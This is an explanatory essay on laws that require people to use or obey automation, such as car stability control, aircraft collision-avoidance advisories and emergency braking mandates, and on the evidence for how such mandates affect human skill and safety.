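# Laws that require people to defer to automation, and their effect on human skill

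## How a law can require people to defer to a machine

Many laws require people to let automatic equipment do part of a task, and some require them to follow the equipment's instructions. In the United States, every new car must have electronic stability control, a computer that brakes a single wheel when the car starts to slide away from the path the driver is steering. The driver does not ask for the braking and may not notice it. Airline pilots have a more explicit duty to defer. Their collision-avoidance equipment tracks other aircraft and, when one comes too close, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a European rule of the air as published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, requires the pilot to follow that instruction at once, even if it conflicts with an order from air traffic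 control.

Both laws lead people to defer to a machine, which means letting its action or advice replace their own judgement. Engineers have worried about this for decades because people who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, and they may one day have to take it over from the machine.

### Five kinds of mandate

A mandate here means a binding rule that requires someone to install, use, consult or obey automation, or that forbids them to overrule it. These kinds of mandate differ in which decisions they leave to the person.

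| Duty | Example | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the machine | A manufacturer must build stability control into every new car | How to drive, and sometimes whether to switch the system off |
| Use the machine | A crew must fly with the collision-avoidance system switched on | Whether to follow its advice, unless another rule settles that |
| Consult the machine | A judge must read a computed risk score before ruling on bail | The ruling itself |
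| Obey the machine | A pilot must climb when the system orders a climb | Whether obeying would endanger the aircraft |
| Accept the machine's action as final | Traders must stop when a fall in prices triggers an automatic halt | What to do before the halt and after it |

The duty to fit leaves people less to do than the duty to obey, although it looks like the mildest of these duties because it falls on the manufacturer and places no new duty on the driver. *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), a rule from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, allows the manufacturer to add a switch that turns the system off in advance, but the system must normally come back on the next time the driver starts the car. If the system is on when the car begins to slide, the computer brakes the wheel without any action from the driver. A pilot under a duty to obey still has to hear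 the instruction, understand it and move the controls.

The pilot may still refuse an advisory that would put the aircraft in danger, and the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot-in-command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. This exception is narrow. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has warned that crews may misread their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they see out of the window. The duty to follow advisories applies in every class of airspace and in all weather.

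A duty to consult a machine formally leaves the whole decision to the person, but the person may have good reason to follow the machine for self-protection. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable. They preferred to use the tools anyway because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. We therefore can't reliably predict from a mandate's wording how much people will defer.

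### The skills at stake, and four ways to fall short

Manual control is the skill of hand and eye, such as knowing how far to turn a wheel and how soon to ease off. Diagnosis and judgement mean working out what has gone wrong and choosing what to do about it. Monitoring means watching a process that is going well and noticing when that changes. A mandate can take away practice in one of these skills without affecting the others.

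Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling, which the review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* calls "upskilling inhibition", is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work from the start. Never-skilling is harder to see because, as *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out, a doctor who loses a skill does worse on tests that he or she used to pass, whereas a trainee who never learned it has no earlier result to compare against. The paper also reports that direct evidence of never-skilling among clinical trainees is still lacking. Closer evidence comes from an experiment with high school students, described in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). Students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but when the researchers withdrew it, they scored below classmates who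 had never used one.

Automation bias is a separate problem that can affect even fully skilled people. It is the tendency to rely on a machine despite contrary evidence. Following a wrong instruction is an error of commission, and failing to act because no alarm sounded is an error of omission. Jovchevski and his co-authors describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, while only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Jovchevski and his co-authors call the bias weak when a person never looks at the contrary evidence and strong when a person looks at it but follows the machine anyway.

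People can therefore defer to a machine without automation bias. It can be rational to follow a system that reliably outperforms people when nobody has time to check its output. A pilot may also obey an advisory because the law requires it, without overestimating the computer.

A person can also be unaware of the current situation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this as a loss of situation awareness, the perception and understanding of what is going on around them. A surgeon with thirty years' experience who walks into an operation halfway through has lost no skill, but still needs a few minutes to catch up before operating. Deskilling takes much longer to repair, and practice does little for someone who trusts the machine too much.

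### Bainbridge's argument

The standard account of how these troubles arise is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). It is mainly about process plants, where an operator in a control room keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at the right levels, but it also takes some examples from the flight deck.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates every task that he or she knows how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, which may have little to do with one another, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

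Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for a long time may become a novice again. He will also have trouble telling whether a swing in the output comes from a fault or from his own misjudged correction.

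Diagnosis also suffers, but for different reasons. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm within seconds doesn't have that time.

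All this matters most when the automation hands control to a person. That usually happens because something is wrong, so the operator has to take unusual actions and needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

Bainbridge thought that people could not do pure monitoring, and called the monitor's job an "impossible task". Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer also decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet the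 plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

She added that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and that there was some concern that the plants relied on skills later operators would not have. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

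She suggests that operators could take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot supply a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, in her view they should not build the plant.

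Bainbridge reasoned from other people's experiments and did not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some of the studies she cited found that automation helped. In a complex cockpit simulation, overall control was better with an autopilot than without one. In another study, pilots reported more planning during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, perhaps because it left them free to think. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises later research that found pilots' manual skills largely intact and their thinking skills worse off, so the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge discussed first may be the smaller one.

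The core of the argument has nevertheless held up well. A review thirty years later, *The ironies of automation*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Researchers now call the pattern the lumberjack analogy. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) explains that more automation improves routine performance but makes people significantly worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction. They argue that supervising these agents for long periods erodes the abilities needed to supervise them.

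Singh and colleagues model the problem mathematically over two periods. An employer decides how to divide work between a worker and an AI system that outperforms the worker when it functions but fails with some probability. Giving work to the worker lowers output in the first period but builds skill for the second. If workers cannot leave for another employer, the only reason to do this is to have a usable fallback. Giving the worker practice can make most sense when the system is moderately reliable, because a system that never fails needs no fallback and one that fails often is barely worth installing. The employer in this model is free to choose, but a law that requires people to use or obey the machine removes part of that choice and can fix the amount of practice at a level no employer would have picked.

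### When a law is to blame

A mandate and a loss of skill can occur together without one causing the other. To blame a law for lost skill, one must show that the skill existed, that it declined, that it still mattered, and that voluntary adoption of the automation would not have caused the same decline.

The first condition, that people had the skill to begin with, is easy to overlook. Stability control can brake a single wheel, which drivers could never do because a car has one brake pedal for all four. It might have eroded their ability to steer out of a skid, but one would have to show that ordinary drivers had that ability. In a case of never-skilling, where a person never acquires the skill, the comparison has to be with people who trained before the machine was introduced.

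To show that skill has declined, researchers have to test people with the automation switched off. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that good performance with assistance does not reliably show what a clinician can do alone. Even the results of unassisted tests can be disputed. In a much-cited study of colonoscopy, hospitals introduced an AI aid for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Experienced doctors' detection rate in examinations without the aid then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists the objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only nineteen doctors, and it did not report how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths also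 did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The drop is a reason for concern and for a better study, but it does not establish deskilling.

Whether a skill still matters depends on what happens when the machine fails. *AI as Teammate* gives the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread and never learned to operate without it, on the grounds that they do not need to. Surgeons sometimes have to convert a keyhole operation into an open one, though, and then someone in the room needs the older skill, so the example is less clear-cut than it sounds. Bainbridge's more general guide is that the operator's skill matters less if a process is simple and cheap to shut down, because the automation can do that itself. A pilot's skill matters more because an aircraft in the air has to be kept flying.

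Arguments about mandates often overlook how much automation would have been adopted without the law. The American regulator, NHTSA, had to account for this when it estimated the benefits of compulsory stability control. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) reports that manufacturers had already put the system in about 29% of light vehicles of model year 2006 and planned to reach 71% by 2011. The agency expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it, but attributed to the rule only the 1,547 to 2,534 lives saved by going from 71% to 100%. Any estimate of the driving skill lost because of the rule should likewise exclude vehicles that would have had the system anyway.

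The baseline for the subtraction is uncertain. Congress had ordered a rule against rollovers in 2005, so some manufacturers may have made their plans expecting a mandate. If so, the law had a larger effect than the agency claimed. Installation figures also don't measure the effect on skill. While a technology is voluntary, some people continue to work without it and maintain the old skill, so requiring the last of them to use it may reduce skill by more than their numbers suggest. It is much harder to estimate how much practice drivers or pilots would have kept up without the law than to find out how many cars manufacturers plan to equip.

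## Electronic stability control in cars

Researchers have good crash data on stability control, but it is doubtful whether ordinary drivers ever had the skill that it replaces.

### How the computer chooses a wheel to brake

A car rotates as it follows a bend, and engineers call the speed of this rotation the yaw rate. NHTSA gives the example of a car driving round a large circle. If the car covers half the circle in ten seconds, it turns 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees a second.

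Sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel, the car's speed, its sideways acceleration and its yaw rate. The computer uses the steering angle and the speed to work out how fast the car should be rotating if it is doing what the driver wants. For a steady turn, the standard formula is:

yaw rate = v × δ / (L + K × v²)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L is the distance between the axles in metres. K describes how much less sharply the car turns as it goes faster. A car might be travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with its front wheels turned by 0.05 radians (just under three degrees). If L is 2.7 metres and K is 0.003 s²/m, the top of the fraction is 1.25 and the bottom is 2.7 + 1.875, or 4.575. The intended yaw rate is therefore about 0.27 radians (16 degrees) per second.

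Now suppose that the gyroscope, which measures the car's rotation, reads 25 degrees a second. To follow a curve at that speed and yaw rate, the car would need a sideways acceleration of about 10.9 m/s², which is more than the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can supply. The car can't be following a tighter curve, so its rear must be sliding outwards, which is called oversteer. Without a correction, the car will soon be travelling sideways. In a left-hand bend, the computer briefly brakes the right front wheel, which turns the nose back to the right.

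If the gyroscope had read 8 instead, the front tyres would be sliding and the car would be running wide, which is called understeer. The computer would then brake the left rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend. In both cases it also cuts engine power, and it keeps measuring and adjusting the braking until the car's actual rotation matches the intended one. The formula doesn't include how slippery the road is, so real systems also estimate how far the car is sliding sideways.

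A driver has one pedal for all four brakes and so can correct the car's direction only by steering. Steering becomes less effective when correction is most needed, because each extra degree turns the car less as the tyres approach the greatest sideways force they can produce. Electronic stability control can brake a single wheel, which still works at that point. NHTSA concluded that the system can correct the car's direction more powerfully than even an expert driver can without it.

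The system cannot create grip, though. A car that enters a bend much too fast will still drift off the road, although it should not spin. The system also does not help a driver who falls asleep and leaves the road.

### What the American standard requires

Standard No. 126 covers new cars, vans, pickups, SUVs and buses with a maximum loaded weight of up to 4,536 kg. The agency phased it in, requiring manufacturers to put a complying system in 55% of the vehicles they built in the year from September 2008, 75% the next year, 95% the year after that, and nearly all from September 2011. The agency estimated the cost of stability control at $111 a vehicle, plus $368 if the vehicle did not already have antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking.

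The standard combines a list of equipment with a driving test. For example, the system must be able to brake each of the four wheels separately and reduce engine power. The agency wrote the list because it had no practical, repeatable test for understeer and did not want to delay the rule for several years while it developed one.

In the driving test, called the sine-with-dwell test, a machine steers the car. Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025), which reproduces the American text, sets out the steps. Testers first drive at 80 km/h and find the steering-wheel angle, called A, that produces a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g. The car then coasts at 80 km/h on dry pavement while the machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other. The movement follows a sine wave at 0.7 cycles a second, with a half-second pause at the second peak. The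 maneuver takes just under two seconds and resembles a violent swerve around an obstacle.

The first run uses an angle of 1.5A, and each later run adds 0.5A. The last run uses 6.5A or 270 degrees, whichever is greater, up to 300 degrees. The testers then repeat the series with the first swing in the opposite direction.

To pass, the car must stop rotating soon after the steering wheel returns to the centre. One second later, its yaw rate may be no more than 35% of the peak it reached after the steering reversed, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. Most cars without stability control would spin in this test. A car that barely responded to its steering could easily meet these limits, so the standard also sets a minimum sideways movement. In runs at 5A or more, the car must have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering begins, or 1.52 metres if it is rated above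 3,500 kg.

The system must come back on each time the car is started, even if the driver had switched it off, with a few exceptions. The main ones are certain four-wheel-drive settings for driving off-road or on roads covered in snow, sand or dirt. A warning light generally has to stay on while the system is off.

NHTSA allowed the off switch partly because drivers sometimes need to spin their wheels, for instance to get out of deep snow. It also feared that without a switch some owners would disable the system for good. Consumers Union wanted the system to turn back on automatically at 25 mph. The agency refused, because this would hinder drivers on racetracks and might tempt them to disconnect the system permanently. It does let manufacturers restrict the switch. For example, it had no objection to a design Honda described that overrides the switch when tyre pressure is low.

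Drivers can switch the system off in advance, but once a skid has begun they have no time to reach for the switch, so in practice they cannot override it. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis, FMVSS No. 126, Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) records that some members of the public objected to the rule because the system might take control away from the driver at a critical moment. This objection has some merit for speed, since the computer can slow the car while the driver is pressing the accelerator, but less for direction, because the computer tries to turn the car the way the driver is steering.

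### How many crashes it prevents

Before the agency issued its rule, researchers at the University of Iowa tested 120 ordinary drivers in a simulator, half with stability control and half without. Each driver faced three emergencies: a vehicle backing out of a driveway into the driver's lane while another approached in the next lane, a bend that tightened without warning, and a gust of wind that pushed the car towards oncoming traffic. Drivers without the system lost control in 50 of 179 runs, compared with 6 of 179 for drivers with it. The benefit was much the same for men and women and for all three age groups.

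A simulator cannot show how people behave over years of ordinary driving, so the agency also used crash records. For the 2007 rule, it used police reports from seven states to compare models before and after they received the system. Most of the vehicles with stability control were still luxury models, whose owners may not drive like other people.

Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, repeated the comparison for fatal crashes with a wider range of vehicles, covering 59 car models and 54 light truck models (including SUVs, pickups and vans). He used at most three model years on either side of the change, so that the vehicles differed as little as possible in other ways. He then compared the number of relevant crashes with the number in a control group of crashes that the system could hardly have affected, such as those in which another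 driver hit the vehicle from behind.

Cars without electronic stability control had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 control crashes, a ratio of 0.246. Cars with it had 98 fatal rollovers and 986 control crashes, a ratio of 0.099, which is 59.5% lower.

| Reduction in crashes with stability control | Estimate for the 2007 rule, crashes of all severities | 2014 evaluation, fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
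| Single-vehicle crashes, cars | 34% | 37.8% |
| Single-vehicle crashes, SUVs (2007) or all light trucks (2014) | 59% | 55.9% |
| Single-vehicle rollovers, cars | 71% | 59.5% |
| Single-vehicle rollovers, SUVs (2007) or all light trucks (2014) | 84% | 74.0% |
| Driver at fault in a crash with another vehicle, cars | 11% | 16.1% |
| Driver at fault in a crash with another vehicle, SUVs (2007) or all light trucks (2014) | 16% | 16.1% |

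The columns are not strictly comparable because the crashes and some definitions differ. Even so, the estimated benefit for single-vehicle crashes largely held as the system spread beyond luxury cars, while the estimated benefit for rollovers fell somewhat. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV reached a similar result from 15 international studies, in which the estimated risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash was 30% to 50% lower in ordinary cars with the system.

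The newest American evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), is less precise. It used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 and found that the system reduced the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 67%, so the data are consistent with either a modest benefit or a very large one. Webb had to exclude about half of the vehicles because they had no recorded travel speed.

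NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimated that the system saved about 7,000 lives over those five years, including 1,949 in 2015. The estimate is probably low because it covers only single-vehicle crashes and only models that had the system as standard equipment. It measures the effect of the technology as a whole, not of the law alone.

The law's effect on adoption depends on the type of vehicle. Voluntary adoption had been rising quickly, from 10% of light vehicles in model year 2003 to 29% in 2006. In model year 2008, the last before the phase-in, 69% of new light trucks had stability control, compared with only 25% of new cars. The share of new cars then rose to 47% in 2009, 76% in 2010, 92% in 2011 and 100% in 2012. This rise closely follows the legal timetable, so the mandate probably sped up adoption in cars considerably, though manufacturers'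 earlier plans suggest that some of the increase would have happened without it.

### Whether drivers take more risks

Drivers who feel safer may drive faster or pay less attention, and so use up part of the protection. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation.

Surveys give some reason to expect drivers to take less care when they have stability control. In a Canadian telephone survey of 1,017 people who drove recent vehicles with the system, 63% knew that their vehicle had it. Of those who knew, 90% thought it made the vehicle safer to drive, and 23% had noticed lasting changes in how they drove, though not necessarily dangerous ones. Those who had noticed changes made up about one in seven of all the drivers surveyed. In another survey, of 2,000 car owners, drivers reported driving more carelessly when they believed they had the system. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and they provide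 little evidence about drivers who don't know they have stability control but might still adapt to a car that feels steadier.

Crash records provide a better test. Kahane compared actual crashes, so his figures already include the effects of any extra risk that drivers took. Single-vehicle crashes fell by more than a third, which would not have happened if adaptation had cancelled most of the benefit. Webb's estimate is less useful here because it compares vehicles travelling at the same speed, and driving faster is the most obvious way for drivers to offset the protection.

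If stability control had made drivers much more reckless, crashes with pedestrians and cyclists should have become more common, because the system does little to prevent them. In most of these crashes, the driver has not lost control of the vehicle. Kahane found that fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists were 4.7% more frequent in vehicles with the system, but the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers may therefore have become slightly more reckless, but a large change is unlikely.

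Researchers worried about this because of antilock brakes, which let the driver keep steering during an emergency stop and performed very well on test tracks. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, however, drivers with antilock brakes had about as many crashes as colleagues without them, and observers who rode as passengers noted riskier driving. Stability control may have avoided this result because it acts rarely and often unnoticed, whereas drivers can feel antilock brakes through the pedal and try them out on any wet road.

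### A skill that most drivers never had

Before stability control, drivers whose rear wheels began to slide had to countersteer, or briefly turn the wheel away from the direction they wanted to go. If the law caused drivers to lose a skill, it was mainly countersteering.

NHTSA thought that a highly skilled driver could often save a car in this way, but an average driver in a panic probably would not. Ordinary driving provides almost no practice at it. In normal use a car turns in proportion to the movement of the steering wheel, and everything most drivers have learned depends on this. On a dry road, the relationship changes above about half a g of sideways acceleration, and the car may also respond more slowly. The car in the worked example was already past that point, at about 0.7 g, before it began to spin. With stability control, a driver's ordinary habits are still the right ones in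 an emergency.

The agency based this argument on how cars behave and did not test how many drivers could countersteer. The Iowa results suggest that ordinary drivers could often keep control without the system, since they did so in 129 of 179 runs, though perhaps without countersteering. Experience also seems to help. In two simulator experiments on a slippery road, novice truck drivers collided more often than experienced ones. But these were professional drivers, and avoiding a collision takes more than controlling a skid.

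Norway and Finland made training on slippery roads compulsory, with disappointing results. Norway introduced its course for new drivers in 1979, and a later evaluation found that crash rates rose among young men. In Finland, researchers did not find the expected fall in crashes on slippery roads. A Swedish experiment suggests why. Instructors trained one group of learners to brake and swerve on a slippery surface, and showed another group how easily they could lose control. The first group rated their own skill more highly but performed no better. A short course may therefore give drivers more confidence than ability, and lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. These results do not show that countersteering is useless to someone who has practised it for years.

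It is therefore plausible that most drivers never had the skill that the law replaced, though the evidence is indirect. Rally drivers and people who have spent many winters driving on snow and ice are more likely to have had it. They can still practise if their car has a switch that fully disables the system, but the law does not require manufacturers to provide one. New drivers may never learn to control a skid, but few earlier drivers seem to have learned either.

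The crash evaluations cannot show whether drivers have become worse at controlling skids, because they did not test drivers who were used to the system with it switched off. The question still has some practical importance, because the system can fail and older cars do not have it. In 2014, vehicles from model year 2006 or later with stability control still made up less than half of those registered in the United States. Someone who learned to drive in a new car could easily have later bought an old one without it.

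Electronic stability control could also weaken drivers' judgment of how fast they can safely take a bend. Drivers who feel a small slide learn that they are going too fast for the road. If the computer corrects the slide before they feel it, they may take the same bend at the same speed the next day. Consumers Union wanted the car to alert the driver whenever the system acted, because its engineers had found that such warnings drew attention to slippery roads. NHTSA declined to require this. In its simulator tests, a flashing light made drivers look at the dashboard twice instead of once, although they did not crash more often. When the only warning was a sound, about twice as many drivers left the road. The agency left manufacturers free to choose, and began testing a light that comes on just after the system has acted.

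## Off-switches in cars and mandates that drivers rejected

NHTSA had reason to fear that owners would disconnect stability control if it had no off switch. Twice in the 1970s the agency had required equipment that people then disconnected, and both mandates were fully or partly undone before the decade ended.

### The seat-belt interlock

American cars of the early 1970s had seat belts, but many people did not wear them. LSU Law Center's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) recounts that the government let manufacturers choose between automatic restraints and an ignition interlock. The manufacturers chose the interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the belts were in use.

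The interlock rule took effect on 15 August 1973, for cars of model year 1974. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the car would start only if the driver was in the seat and the belts were either latched or pulled out by more than four inches. A warning sounded if the belts were unfastened during the trip. Drivers had got around earlier belt reminders by leaving the belt fastened behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so that it could not retract, and the interlock was meant to prevent both. But a driver could still pull the belt out far enough to start the car and put up with the noise, and some owners disconnected the device.

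Many others complained to Congress, which passed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect. Its ban, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2009), prevented any safety standard from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply. It also prevented standards from using a belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. In 2012, Congress dropped the limit on buzzers and allowed standards to accept an interlock. Under the current text, *Nonuse of safety belts*, NHTSA still may not require an interlock.

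Drivers objected to the interlock because it took away a decision they were used to making, and they noticed the loss every time they started the car. It did not threaten their driving skill, since fastening a belt takes none. A writer for The Detroit Bureau, a motoring news site, estimated that the reversal led to 175,000 unnecessary deaths over the next 35 years. This is a rough guess that assumes drivers would have kept the interlock connected. The same writer noted that manufacturers had only six months to prepare for the interlock requirement.

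### Antilock brakes on trucks

Heavy trucks need much more room to stop than cars, and a truck whose wheels lock can jackknife, with the trailer swinging round towards the cab. NHTSA tried to solve both problems with Standard No. 121, which took effect for trucks in March 1975. It required trucks to stop within a set distance without leaving a 12-foot-wide lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment.

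The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration maintained that its rule did not require any particular device. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that manufacturers could not in practice comply without antilock brakes. In these brakes, a small computer on each axle senses that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake. A performance standard can therefore effectively require a device without naming it.

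Many trucks also needed stronger front brakes to stop in the shorter distance. These made a truck safer while its antilock computer worked but more dangerous if it failed, because the driver might then have to make an emergency stop with brakes that locked the wheels more easily than an older truck's and so were harder to control.

Antilock devices often failed. Consolidated Freightways, a haulage company, checked a sample of its trailers and found that 65% of the devices malfunctioned. General Motors found 59% out of action in its own check, and a later survey by Consolidated Freightways found 48%. Radio interference caused some brakes to fail without warning. Some warning lights stayed off when the system had failed, while others flashed continuously until the driver or fleet manager disconnected them. Greyhound, the bus company, disconnected the antilock devices on its new buses as soon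 as they arrived.

These checks covered few vehicles and came from companies that had to pay to comply with the rule, so the percentages may be too high. NHTSA had little contrary evidence. It had relied on assurances from some manufacturers and the absence of reported accidents, and had tested only three tractor-trailers built to the standard. Many faults appeared only after the trucks had been in use for a while, so inspecting new equipment would not have revealed them.

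The agency repeatedly relaxed the rule in response. Its first proposal required vehicles to stop from 60 mph within 217 feet, and by 1976 it allowed 293 feet. Even so, in April 1978 the court struck down the 60 mph stopping distances and suspended the parts of the standard that in effect required antilock brakes and heavier axles. The court accepted that the agency's goals were reasonable and that antilock brakes would improve safety once perfected, but it held that the agency must first produce better evidence that the equipment was reliable in use. The rest of the standard remained in force, according to *FMVSS Interpretation* (Levin, 1978), a letter from NHTSA's chief counsel to a trailer manufacturer.

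Requiring antilock systems too early was expensive. They added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck, and a White House economic council estimated that the standard could cost as much as $400 million a year in capital. Buyers had little faith in the systems. When another court suspended the rule for about two weeks in January 1976, manufacturers immediately began building trucks without them, the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported in *Chaos in USA*.

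The delay may have mattered more than the money. NHTSA did not require antilock brakes on heavy vehicles again until 1995, seventeen years after the ruling, when it issued *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking*. It acted then because Congress had passed a law on the subject in 1991. Some of the delay would have happened anyway while engineers improved the equipment, but when a mandate fails publicly, the next one is also harder to propose.

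The second mandate lasted, even though it did not guarantee drivers an off switch. William Trescott petitioned NHTSA to drop the antilock requirement, require a switch, or require an automatic shutoff above 55 mph. He argued, among other things, that antilock brakes allow incompetent people to drive trucks, which is a complaint about never-skilling. NHTSA rejected his petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*.

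### Intelligent speed assistance in Europe

The European Union has given drivers much more freedom to refuse. Intelligent speed assistance alerts the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit, or slows the car down. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, new models needed the system from July 2022, and all new cars from July 2024.

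The car can find the speed limit by reading road signs with a camera, by looking up its position on a digital map, or by combining the two. A camera may miss a sign behind a parked lorry or read one that applies only to a side road, and a map may be out of date. Signs also differ between countries, so the EU's technical rules (EUR-Lex, 2023) include a catalogue of speed-limit signs for each member state, which approval authorities use to test the systems.

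Manufacturers may choose among four kinds of feedback: a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, or automatic speed control. With speed control, the car cuts engine power at the speed limit, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator further. Drivers can ignore the sound or vibration, so neither needs an override.

In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, favours the versions that cut engine power. It estimates that such systems could reduce road deaths by 20%. It expects much less from the simplest version, which beeps for at most five seconds after the car passes the speed limit. Beeping annoys drivers, so they are more likely to switch the system off. Allowing manufacturers to choose the beep may therefore have removed much of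 the regulation's benefit. However, the 20% estimate comes from an organisation that wanted the stronger version, and it depends on how often drivers override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator.

Drivers may also switch the whole system off, but it must come back on the next time they start the car. Someone who turns it off because it misread the limit on one road does not disable it permanently for themselves or the next driver. While the rules were in draft, ETSC argued that switching off should take several steps, so that drivers would not confuse it with a temporary override. A driver overtaking a tractor needs a few seconds of extra speed and has no reason to disable the system for the whole journey.

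The mandate's effect depends on how many drivers leave the system on. The EU anticipated this and requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with it on and off. Those ratios don't measure how often the system gets the limit wrong, but if drivers often switch it off, that would be one sign that they don't trust it.

### Automatic emergency braking in America

Automatic emergency braking detects a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require it, and the agency issued Standard No. 127 in May 2024. The agency estimates that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

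The system must work at speeds of up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians. On the test track, the car must stop without touching the target. When the target is a stationary car, it must do this at up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver. In further tests at 70 to 100 km/h, a robot presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning, so the tests at the highest speeds check whether the system can add enough to a driver's own braking. In one of the tests for false alarms, the car must not brake hard as it approaches a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in the road.

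The standard for automatic emergency braking is stricter about off switches than the one for stability control. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), forbids manufacturers to provide a control that takes the system below the required performance, except in police vehicles. The system may also turn off when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when another system that would interfere with it is active. It must come back on at the next start unless the car is still in low-range mode for off-road driving. The requirements do not mention drivers overriding the system while it is braking, so manufacturers can decide whether, for example, pressing the accelerator hard cancels the braking.

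Carmakers asked for a switch to turn off automatic emergency braking in situations where it might brake wrongly, such as driving in a parade or on a racetrack, following a cycling race, or carrying a kayak on the roof that sticks out over the windscreen. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) rejected the request. The agency replied that a well-designed system would recognise the kayak and turn itself off, and that existing exceptions covered some of the other cases. This is a demanding requirement, because the system must detect the situations in which it is unreliable.

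Volkswagen offered data from Europe, where drivers may switch emergency braking off. The data covered more than 30,000 cars and over 12 million trips, and drivers turned the system off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars. The carmakers concluded that drivers had switched it off on fewer than 0.005% of trips. That looks slightly too low, since 60 cars with eleven deactivations each would already make up about 0.0055%, unless some deactivations fell within the same trip. But even a rate several times higher would be tiny. NHTSA correctly objected that American roads and drivers are different, but this does not explain why Americans would use the switch so much more. The figures suggest that allowing a switch would reduce safety only slightly, and that few drivers would miss having one. They provide little evidence about speed assistance, which drivers are likely to notice far more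 often than emergency braking.

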